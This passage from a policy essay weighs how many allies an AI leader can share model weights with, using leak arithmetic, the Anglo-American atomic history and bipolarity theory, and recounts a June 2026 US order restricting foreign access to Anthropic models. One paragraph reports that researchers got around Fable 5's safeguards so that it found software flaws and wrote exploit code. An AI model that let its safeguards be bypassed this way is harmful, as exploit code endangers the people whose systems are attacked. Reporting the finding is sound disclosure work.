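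The third proposal, *AI and Grand Strategy*, uses "restraint" differently, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. It was written by Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Washington think tank that published it. They do not see China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States safe, and they would rely less on punitive trade restrictions. This would come closer to Monteiro's advice that a leading state should not hold back a rival's growth. But they include no mechanism to stop a later president from reversing the policy, and they note that American military operations seemed to be increasing as they wrote.

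## How many allies to admit when each of them can leak

Proposals for restraint concern what a leader in AI promises its rival. The leader also has to agree terms with its allies and decide how many of them can have access to its best models. A new ally can bring chips, researchers, customers and political support, but it also gives foreign intelligence services more staff to recruit and more networks to hack.

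### What another member adds

A broad coalition has more legitimacy than a narrow one, leaves fewer states free to balance against the leader, and gives the leader's companies more markets. But only a few allies can add much to the lead. Zelikow and colleagues write that the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the supply of AI hardware outside China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so a coalition without the Netherlands could not be sure of keeping them out of China.

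Most allies have few chips to contribute. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). By Segal's figures, the American share is about 75%. If every country except China gave its chips to American labs, those labs would have about 13% more computing power. In the simple model of research that Tadepalli used, this would speed up their progress by only about 6%.

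Allies therefore help the leader more by denying China equipment than by pooling equipment of their own, which is a reason to admit the countries that make it. A thirtieth member that makes none would add customers and votes but would hardly lengthen the lead.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose that every member holds a copy of the leader's best model weights and has a 3% chance of leaking them in any year, whatever happens to the others. The chance that a coalition of *n* members gets through the year without a leak is 0.97 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is

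1 − 0.97^*n*.

The 3% is an assumption, not an estimate. The last column of the table applies the resulting leak rate to the half-pace case from the earlier illustration of repeated theft.

| Members with the weights | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within five years | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 37% | 21.0 months |
| 12 | 31% | 84% | 14.8 months |
| 30 | 60% | 99% | 9.3 months |

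Under these assumptions, the leader could share its weights with a coalition of up to about 19 members, including itself, and still keep an average gap of 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's target range. A coalition of 30 could keep the same gap only if its members made the leader more than twice as fast relative to its rival, which their chips alone could not do.

Members will not all be equally careful. Suppose that nine of the 12 have a 1% chance of leaking and the other three have a 9% chance. The average is still 3%, and the chance of at least one leak is still 31%. If the leader drops the three careless members, the chance falls to 9%, the same as for a coalition of three average members. The leader should therefore worry more about the coalition's least secure members than about its size.

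The leader may be one of the least secure members of the alliance, since its labs are the most attractive target. If its labs had a 30% chance of leaking each year, adding 11 allies with a 3% chance each would raise the yearly chance of at least one leak to about 50%. Keeping every ally out would avoid that large increase, but the 30% risk from the leader's own labs would remain.

The calculation also treats leaks as independent, which they would not be. If several members ran the same flawed software, one attack might expose them all, and the true chance of at least one leak would be lower than the table shows. But an intelligence service that fails in one country can try another, which makes a leak somewhere more likely.

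Tiered access changes the result most, because an ally can use a model over a network without holding its weights. Suppose that three of 30 members hold the weights and the other 27 only send questions to the model, each with a 0.2% chance a year of letting a thief reach the weights. The chance of a leak is then about 14% a year, instead of 60% if all 30 held them. Users could still distill the model, but Chinese companies already appear to do that through ordinary accounts and resellers, so admitting allied users would add little risk of distillation.

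### Britain, Canada and the American bomb

Three countries worked together on the wartime atomic project, and Soviet agents penetrated the work in all of them. In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in showing that a bomb was feasible, and the British government responded coolly when President Roosevelt suggested a joint project. By the time Britain wanted a joint project, the Americans had pulled ahead, and in early 1943 American officials sharply restricted what they shared.

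Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation with the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian oversaw the arrangement.

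Britain then sent a mission of scientists to the United States. It included Klaus Fuchs, who had already been spying for the Soviet Union in Britain and would give Moscow its most valuable information about the plutonium bomb. British security officers had cleared him, and General Groves accepted their assurances instead of investigating him separately. A leader that accepts an ally's clearances without checking them also takes on the weaknesses of the ally's vetting.

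But excluding the British would not have kept the bomb secret. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also spied at Los Alamos, were Americans. The project would also have lost some capable people. James Tuck, a member of the British mission, suggested using specially shaped explosives to compress the plutonium evenly, an idea that helped make implosion work.

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied while working on the Canadian part of the Manhattan Project. The news became public in February 1946, while Congress was debating how to control atomic energy. That August, Truman signed the McMahon Act, which ended the sharing of weapons information even with Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement, under which the two countries had worked together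 on the bomb during the war.

The act came too late to stop Fuchs. He had returned to Britain that summer to lead theoretical physics at Harwell, the new atomic research center, and he kept passing secrets to Moscow. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. American and British officials were discussing closer cooperation when Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and his case ended the talks.

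Cooperation on weapons resumed in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, a condition only Britain met. France, which did not qualify, tested its first bomb in 1960. According to Zelikow and colleagues, the Eisenhower administration moved toward wider nuclear sharing and the Kennedy administration retreated from it. These choices, together with decisions by West Germany and Japan, led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

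Exclusion made Britain spend years repeating work but did not keep it from getting the bomb. Britain also built up its own stock of secrets, which American officials could not protect. By 1958 sharing was less risky than in 1946, because the Soviet Union already had atomic and hydrogen bombs. An AI leader could use the same reasoning to decide which weights to share. With the public gap at three to four months in autumn 2026, a leaked model that was a year old would give Chinese developers little they did not already have. Allies would get an outdated model, but they could keep running it if the leader cut them off from newer ones.

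### What AI coalitions would share

Membership can mean very different things, depending on what the leader shares.

| What members receive | What a rival gains from a leak | Whether the leader can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking machines | As much hardware as it can smuggle | No, but it can stop new deliveries, repairs and parts |
| Access to models | Answers for distillation | Yes, almost at once |
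| Weights | A complete model | No |
| Training methods | Faster progress on its own later models | No |

The leader can share access with more allies than it can share anything else, because sharing access gives up the least control. Allies would rather have something the leader can't easily take back, since their hospitals, companies and armed forces would rely on it.

Zelikow and colleagues propose three circles of cooperation. The smallest would work secretly on AI threats and countermeasures. Its members would have to work with extremely dangerous models, including some trained to find out what harm an enemy's AI could do. The group would grow out of the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes. Australia, Canada and New Zealand would not join automatically, even though they already share intelligence with the United States and Britain. Members would have to be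 "ready, willing, and able", which makes security a condition of entry.

A larger circle could include the countries that supply AI hardware. In one version, leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe systems with countries that accepted safeguards on their own AI work, and might enforce the agreement through export controls. Zelikow and colleagues think the idea is worth considering but do not endorse it. They would let China join this circle if it set up an AI safety institute. The widest circle would share scientific findings about safety with countries that had no part in the secret work, including China.

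Amodei would start with democracies that share similar values and gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the coalition's standards. Members would share chips and cooperate on intelligence and secret computing facilities, but he does not specify which members, if any, would receive model weights. Admitting countries in stages would give the leader time to judge a new member's security before sharing more with it. But the later members would probably be riskier, and expelling a member after a leak would not recover the leaked material.

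Amodei also wants each country to keep full authority over its own affairs. That would make the coalition easier to join, but the leader would have to rely on other governments to enforce security, as Groves relied on British vetting. A practical compromise would be to let any member refuse inspections but give model weights only to members that accept them.

The two plans are not entirely independent. Amodei thanks Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, two of Zelikow's co-authors, for commenting on his essay, and Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will join the company.

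The United States has meanwhile built a coalition around hardware. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) describes Pax Silica as an American-led effort to secure the minerals, energy, chips, factories and infrastructure behind AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement about expanding access to AI.

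If all 25 signatories of Pax Silica held the leader's weights, the assumed 3% risk for each would produce a 53% chance of at least one leak each year. But the agreement is mainly about supply chains, so it can grow without spreading the most sensitive secrets. Its main security problem is that chips may reach China through member countries, or that Chinese companies may rent chips in those countries' data centers.

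Pax Silica also includes countries that are not democracies. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as members. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, which analyzes the group's early membership, lists Taiwan only as a guest, although Taiwan is a democracy and the leading producer of advanced AI chips. American officials have evidently given more weight to money, minerals, energy and diplomatic convenience than to how members govern themselves.

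### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could withdraw access when it ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners. The two were versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

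The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the order kept allies from using a model because of an ability that China already had.

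Britain asked for an exemption over the weekend. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that a source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Only weeks earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Britain had also signed the Pax Silica declaration, and it was the first ally Zelikow and colleagues would have admitted to their smallest circle. Its expertise and membership did not protect its access.

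The order alarmed European politicians who agree on little else. Rennolds (2026), in *'Wake-up call'*, reported that Benjamin Haddad, a French minister, and Jordan Bardella, leader of France's far-right National Rally, both called for more investment in domestic AI. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals had been testing the model. According to The Decoder, a European Commission spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, treated the order as a step toward making such cut-offs normal.

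Europe had begun trying to reduce its dependence before the order. On June 3 the European Commission proposed a package that included a plan to triple the EU's data center capacity over five to seven years. Nolan reports that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet its strong European sovereignty standard, and that the Commission had not settled how to pay for the estimated €422 billion investment. After the order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, also favored alliances but doubted that matching American models would be worth the cost.

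American users regained access first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

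Anthropic secured the change by making promises to Washington. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI had also restricted its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. As Sobhan describes them, Lutnick's terms gave allied governments no right to notice, consultation or an exemption.

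A temporary cut-off can be justified if a model really is dangerous, and 18 days is short compared with the 12 years between the McMahon Act and the return of cooperation. But governments cannot assume that every cut-off will be short. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage for a while but later encourage allies to depend less on the United States. The British bomb is a precedent, although few countries today could afford to build a competitive frontier model. If some did, their labs would give thieves more targets, and the United States would have less influence over how well they protected their models.

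### Whether a narrow coalition is still democratic

The United States has far more computing power than all the other democracies combined, so a narrow coalition could have most of what a broad one would have. If preponderance depended only on chips and models, allies would make little difference to whether the democracies had it.

Allies make more difference to whether the lead is democratic in any useful sense. During the June cut-off, the United States was a democracy, but other democracies had no say in its decision and their citizens lost access. A lead held on those terms is an American lead. Allies may still prefer it to a Chinese one, but they would have reason to protect themselves against the United States, as Layne thought American allies were doing when he wrote of "leash-slipping".

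The Quebec Agreement shows that an ally can share in decisions about a dangerous technology. Under it, Britain formally consented in July 1945 to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. Britain gave up its right of consent in January 1948, while trying to recover some of the cooperation it had lost. Even during the war, the right depended on the goodwill of a much stronger partner.

An AI coalition could give members a say without giving each one a copy of the weights. It could promise them notice before cutting them off, a quick way to challenge that decision, and a vote on whether to use the most dangerous capabilities against another state. Requiring several governments to agree might also reassure China somewhat, because a new US president could not turn the lead against it without the other governments' consent. Members would need some secret information to vote sensibly, so this would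 not eliminate leaks. But if 12 governments voted and only three held the weights, the assumed chance of losing the weights would stay close to 9% a year, compared with 31% if all 12 held them.

Such rights would be worth little if the leader could ignore them, and most allies could not force it to honor them. The Netherlands and Japan have more leverage, because American efforts to deny China chipmaking machines depend partly on their export controls. They could refuse to keep enforcing those controls unless they had reliable access to American models. A coalition would be asking a lot of them if it expected them to give up sales to China but left them exposed to another order like the one in June.

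## Whether a two-power balance produced by theft would be stable

If leaks continued for long enough, the United States and China could end up with AI of roughly equal quality. Amodei thinks such a balance would not last, but Waltz argued for decades that two great powers keep the peace better than any larger number. Waltz had in mind states that were strong in everything, so his theory applies to AI only if a state's strength comes to depend mainly on AI. Even then, a balance produced by theft would differ from the one he described, in which both powers had mostly built their strength themselves.

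### Waltz's case for two great powers

Waltz set out the argument in his 1964 essay, developed it in his 1979 book, *Theory of International Politics*, and gave a shorter version in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988).

When there are only two great powers, each knows which state is its one serious rival. When there are five, each has to guess which of the others will threaten it, and may hope that another state will deal with the threat. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain could describe Czechoslovakia as a faraway country of which the British knew nothing. Truman could not say that about Korea in 1950, because a gain for one superpower looked like a loss for the other.

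Allies matter less to a superpower because none is strong enough to change the balance by leaving. When France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, for example, the Soviet Union gained little. Each superpower therefore has to balance its rival by building up its own forces, and it can design its strategy without needing to please its allies.

Waltz also thought two great powers were less likely to misjudge who would oppose them. They were more likely to overreact to each other, but he considered that the smaller danger. Overreaction might waste money on weapons or lead to limited wars, while miscalculation could let events drift into a general war. The two superpowers also did little business with each other, which gave them less to quarrel about.

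In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) used similar reasoning to predict that Europe would become more violent if the superpowers withdrew. He pointed out that two great powers form only one pair that could go to war. He also argued that rough equality between them helps keep the peace, because a stronger state has more to gain from attacking.

Mearsheimer's argument seems to contradict Wohlforth's, but Mearsheimer excluded the case of a state so strong that no other could challenge it. His argument implies that the most dangerous position is to be clearly ahead of a rival that is still strong enough to compete. If AI decided national power, a lead of a few months might put the United States in that position.

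### How much the Cold War shows

Modern history contains only one bipolar system and one unipolar system. Mearsheimer admitted that no study had shown conclusively that bipolarity was more peaceful, and that the argument rested mostly on deduction. Athens and Sparta fought long wars, as did Rome and Carthage, but he thought the records were too incomplete to settle the question.

His figures for the Cold War come from Europe. About 50 million Europeans died in the two world wars, while probably no more than 15,000 people died in Europe's two conflicts between 1945 and 1990. Outside Europe, the superpowers backed opposite sides in much larger wars, and those in Korea and Vietnam killed millions.

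The superpowers also came close to war with each other, most notably over Cuba in 1962. Waltz saw crises as a sign that each side was resisting changes it could not accept, and he worried more when interests clashed without one. This is a reasonable reading of the Berlin blockade, but it makes his theory hard to refute, because both calm and crisis can count in its favor.

Nuclear weapons are the most important rival explanation for the peace, and Waltz accepted much of it. He found it hard to believe that bipolarity alone was responsible. He called nuclear weapons absolute because a state that can retaliate after any attack gains little from having more of them, whereas conventional weapons are relative because their value depends on what the other side has.

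Most military uses of AI are closer to conventional weapons than to nuclear ones, because their value depends more on what the opponent has. For example, a model that finds software flaws is more useful against a defender whose own model misses them. Two AI powers would therefore have to keep comparing their models, and even a short lag could matter. If the United States and China stayed at peace under AI parity, their nuclear weapons would probably be a bigger reason than the parity.

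### Strength that a rival cannot see

After a theft, American and Chinese leaders would still know who their main rival was, but they would know less about how strong it was. Mearsheimer noted that wars of miscalculation are less likely when weapons make relative power easy to estimate. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite pictures soon showed that it was far behind. Satellites could not correct a similar mistake about AI, because they cannot photograph a stolen model.

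Hidden strength also does not deter a rival that is unaware of it, and a thief that revealed its strength could lose its access.

Some uncertainty may help stability, though. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that uncertainty about AI capabilities will persist, making any attempt at global dominance risky and favoring cooperation. Theft could strengthen this effect, because a leader could never be sure that its rival hadn't stolen a copy of its best model.

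Waltz's work on deterrence only partly supports this argument. The possibility of nuclear retaliation is enough to prevent an attack, because a mistake could destroy the attacker. But a state can sensibly launch a conventional attack if it thinks it will probably win. Uncertainty about a rival's AI should therefore do more to deter a nuclear first strike than a cyberattack, because a government could survive a wrong guess about a cyberattack.

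### Parity that depends on a leak

Mearsheimer preferred internal balancing to alliances partly because a state has more control over its own buildup. Theft is a form of internal balancing without this advantage, because it depends on weaknesses in the leader's security. The Soviet Union kept its bomb after Fuchs confessed, but a country that had caught up by stealing model weights would start to fall behind again once the thefts stopped. In the half-pace case of the earlier illustration, the gap would grow from three months to a year over 18 months without a theft.

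The leader might also be able to choose when parity ended. If it discovered a leak, it could wait until a crisis to close it, when the trailing side most needed the latest model. A trailing government that understood this would feel less secure, even if its models matched the leader's on tests, and might be tempted to act while parity lasted.

Stealing weights would not give China equal computing power either. Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House collection, expects computing power to be the main limit on states that steal American models. If the United States had five times as many chips as China, as Segal's figures suggest, and both used the same share of them to run the same model, China could run only a fifth as many copies and would have less capacity for research or hacking.

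Other countries would matter more than Waltz's theory allows. Chinese developers use smuggled chips and data centers in Southeast Asia, while the United States relies on the Netherlands and Japan to keep chipmaking machines out of China. A Dutch decision to sell China the most advanced machines could eventually change the balance far more than France's withdrawal from NATO's command did. *Algorithmic Bipolarity* (Şahin, 2026) instead emphasizes the two AI powers' influence on other countries through technical standards, hardware and infrastructure. That is probably the situation of most countries, since few control anything as important as lithography machines.

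The American and Chinese AI industries are also much more entangled than the American and Soviet economies were. A Chinese developer that distills American models needs continued access to them, and the American government has reasons to end that access. Waltz would expect frequent disputes in such a relationship, like the one over distillation in 2026.

### When more than two states have the model

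Model weights that reached China might spread further. The Chinese government could share them with an ally, a second thief could exploit the same security flaw, or a company could publish a model it had built with stolen material. If ten states had the same model, they would form 45 pairs, compared with one pair in a two-power balance. Waltz argued in 2000 that uncertainty about states' relative capabilities multiplies as the number of powers grows.

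Most of those states would not become poles, because they would lack the armies, industry and chips to use the model as the United States or China could. The world would stay close to bipolar in work that needs many copies of a model, such as AI research, but would be less bipolar in attacks that need only a few copies.

Fearon, who doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence, worries more that it will give small groups access to weapons of mass destruction, according to the Perry World House collection's editors. Wider access to AI could also cause trouble between the two main powers. If a third state used a stolen model to attack American computer networks, officials who knew that China had the same model might blame China. The two powers might therefore be unsure where a danger came from, which the great powers in Waltz's account always knew.

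Mearsheimer himself no longer thinks the world is bipolar. According to India's World, he dates a new multipolar period from 2017 and counts Russia as the third great power. If the leader's weights also reached Russia, they would go to a state with thousands of nuclear warheads but few advanced AI chips.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Michael Mazarr criticizes this proposal in a RAND essay. The proposal depends less on both sides having equally capable models than on each side's ability to sabotage the other's bid for dominance. Each side threatens to act before the other finishes its project, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

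Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage anyway if a rival's AI project seems to endanger their survival, and they think the right measures could make those threats a stable deterrent. The original proposal's measures include communication between the rivals, ways to verify what each is doing, and data centers far from civilians.

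If the proposal worked, it would limit what either side could gain from a lead, so the trailing side would have less need to steal. But each side would have to know when the other was close to a breakthrough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments are likely to misjudge this. Chips and data centers are easier to watch than new algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 model appears to have surprised American officials. A government might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a superintelligence project.

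Such mistakes could be common. Suppose a rival has a project that would justify sabotage in one year out of 20, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90% of those years and 10% of the harmless ones. Over 200 years, they would raise nine correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. If they waited for stronger evidence, they might raise the alarm in only 2% of harmless years but catch only half of the dangerous projects. Most of their alarms would then be correct, but five of the ten dangerous projects would go undetected.

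Theft would make dangerous projects harder to spot, because a state that stole a model would not need the large training run its rival was watching for. Theft is also hard to tell apart from monitoring because, as AI Frontiers points out, the same spying can serve both purposes. A government that tolerated foreign spies for the sake of deterrence might lose its best model to them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but expects it to slow AI progress, not stop it permanently. It also warns that deterrence could become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. The only remaining threat would then be a missile attack, which Mazarr doubts could do enough damage without nuclear warheads.

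Many of the defenses that keep thieves out of a laboratory also keep saboteurs out, which is a problem for a leader that wants both to protect its lead and to rely on mutual sabotage for stability. Better security could leave the trailing side to choose between accepting its rival's dominance and threatening a much more violent attack.

### Faster progress and greater resilience

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the Perry World House collection that faster AI development could make relations between great powers more stable. She thinks the most dangerous period is before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do or intend. Similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Faster development would shorten this period and leave less time for mistakes. Once artificial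 general intelligence existed, governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret their actions, and shared simulations might bring their expectations closer together.

Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests, computing power and other signs. She admits that states can copy, conceal or selectively disclose code. Her argument needs only moderate transparency, but hidden theft would undermine even that.

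The Cold War also gives some reason to doubt that speed would help. Mearsheimer thought two rivals learn over time how far they can push each other, and there were no serious East-West crises in Europe after 1963. By then the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for 14 years. American and Chinese leaders would have much less time to learn if the balance changed with every new model. Brundage sees speed itself as a danger, partly because competitors cut corners on safety.

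Some RAND researchers want governments to prepare for a stable rivalry. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way to live alongside it that leaves people with meaningful control, and a global security architecture that keeps competing states stable enough to build such a world. This is urgent, according to an essay listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary*, because governments are likely to have less time to adapt to artificial general intelligence than nuclear strategists had to adapt to nuclear weapons.

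Researchers at Fudan University wrote that Predd and colleagues' report brought new insights to global governance at a time of impasse. Their interest suggests that Chinese and American scholars could at least discuss such an architecture. Agreement between governments seems more distant, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement.

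Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the Perry World House collection why ordinary arms control would be difficult. Military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military systems recognizable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. A state that secretly used stolen models in its armed forces would have a strong reason to evade those standards.

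Frelinger and Mueller base their strategy for "riding out" the arrival of general intelligence on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country with missile submarines that could survive a first strike had less reason to attack early in a crisis, even if unsure of its enemy's strength. A resilient AI industry and good defenses against AI-enabled forces could have a similar effect.

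Resilience would help whether a rival had built or stolen its AI, even if neither side knew exactly how strong the other was. But if only the United States became more resilient, China might feel less safe, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Both countries would need some confidence that they could survive an attack.

### A balance that both sides built

The nuclear parity of the 1970s had strengths that a balance based on theft would lack. By then both superpowers had their own weapons laboratories, factories and missile forces, so neither could end the parity by catching a spy. Each could use satellites to count the other's missile silos and watch its shipyards. In 1972 the two governments agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers each had and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A trailing state could hardly declare its stolen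 models in a similar agreement, and the leader would be unlikely to agree to let the thefts continue.

Parity based on open-weight models would be easier to observe. British and American institutes could measure the hacking ability of Kimi K3, for instance, without stealing its weights. But everyone else could use the model too, so this would make the balance of AI power less bipolar.

Theft could still lead to a more stable balance. The Soviet Union copied its first atomic bomb but later designed its own weapons. If China used a period of parity to develop its own training methods and advanced chips, it would depend less on stolen models. American officials could then judge its strength partly from its factories and data centers.

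A leader that saw this coming might be tempted to attack first. But Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's that China is unlikely to match America's AI industry without foreign chips soon.
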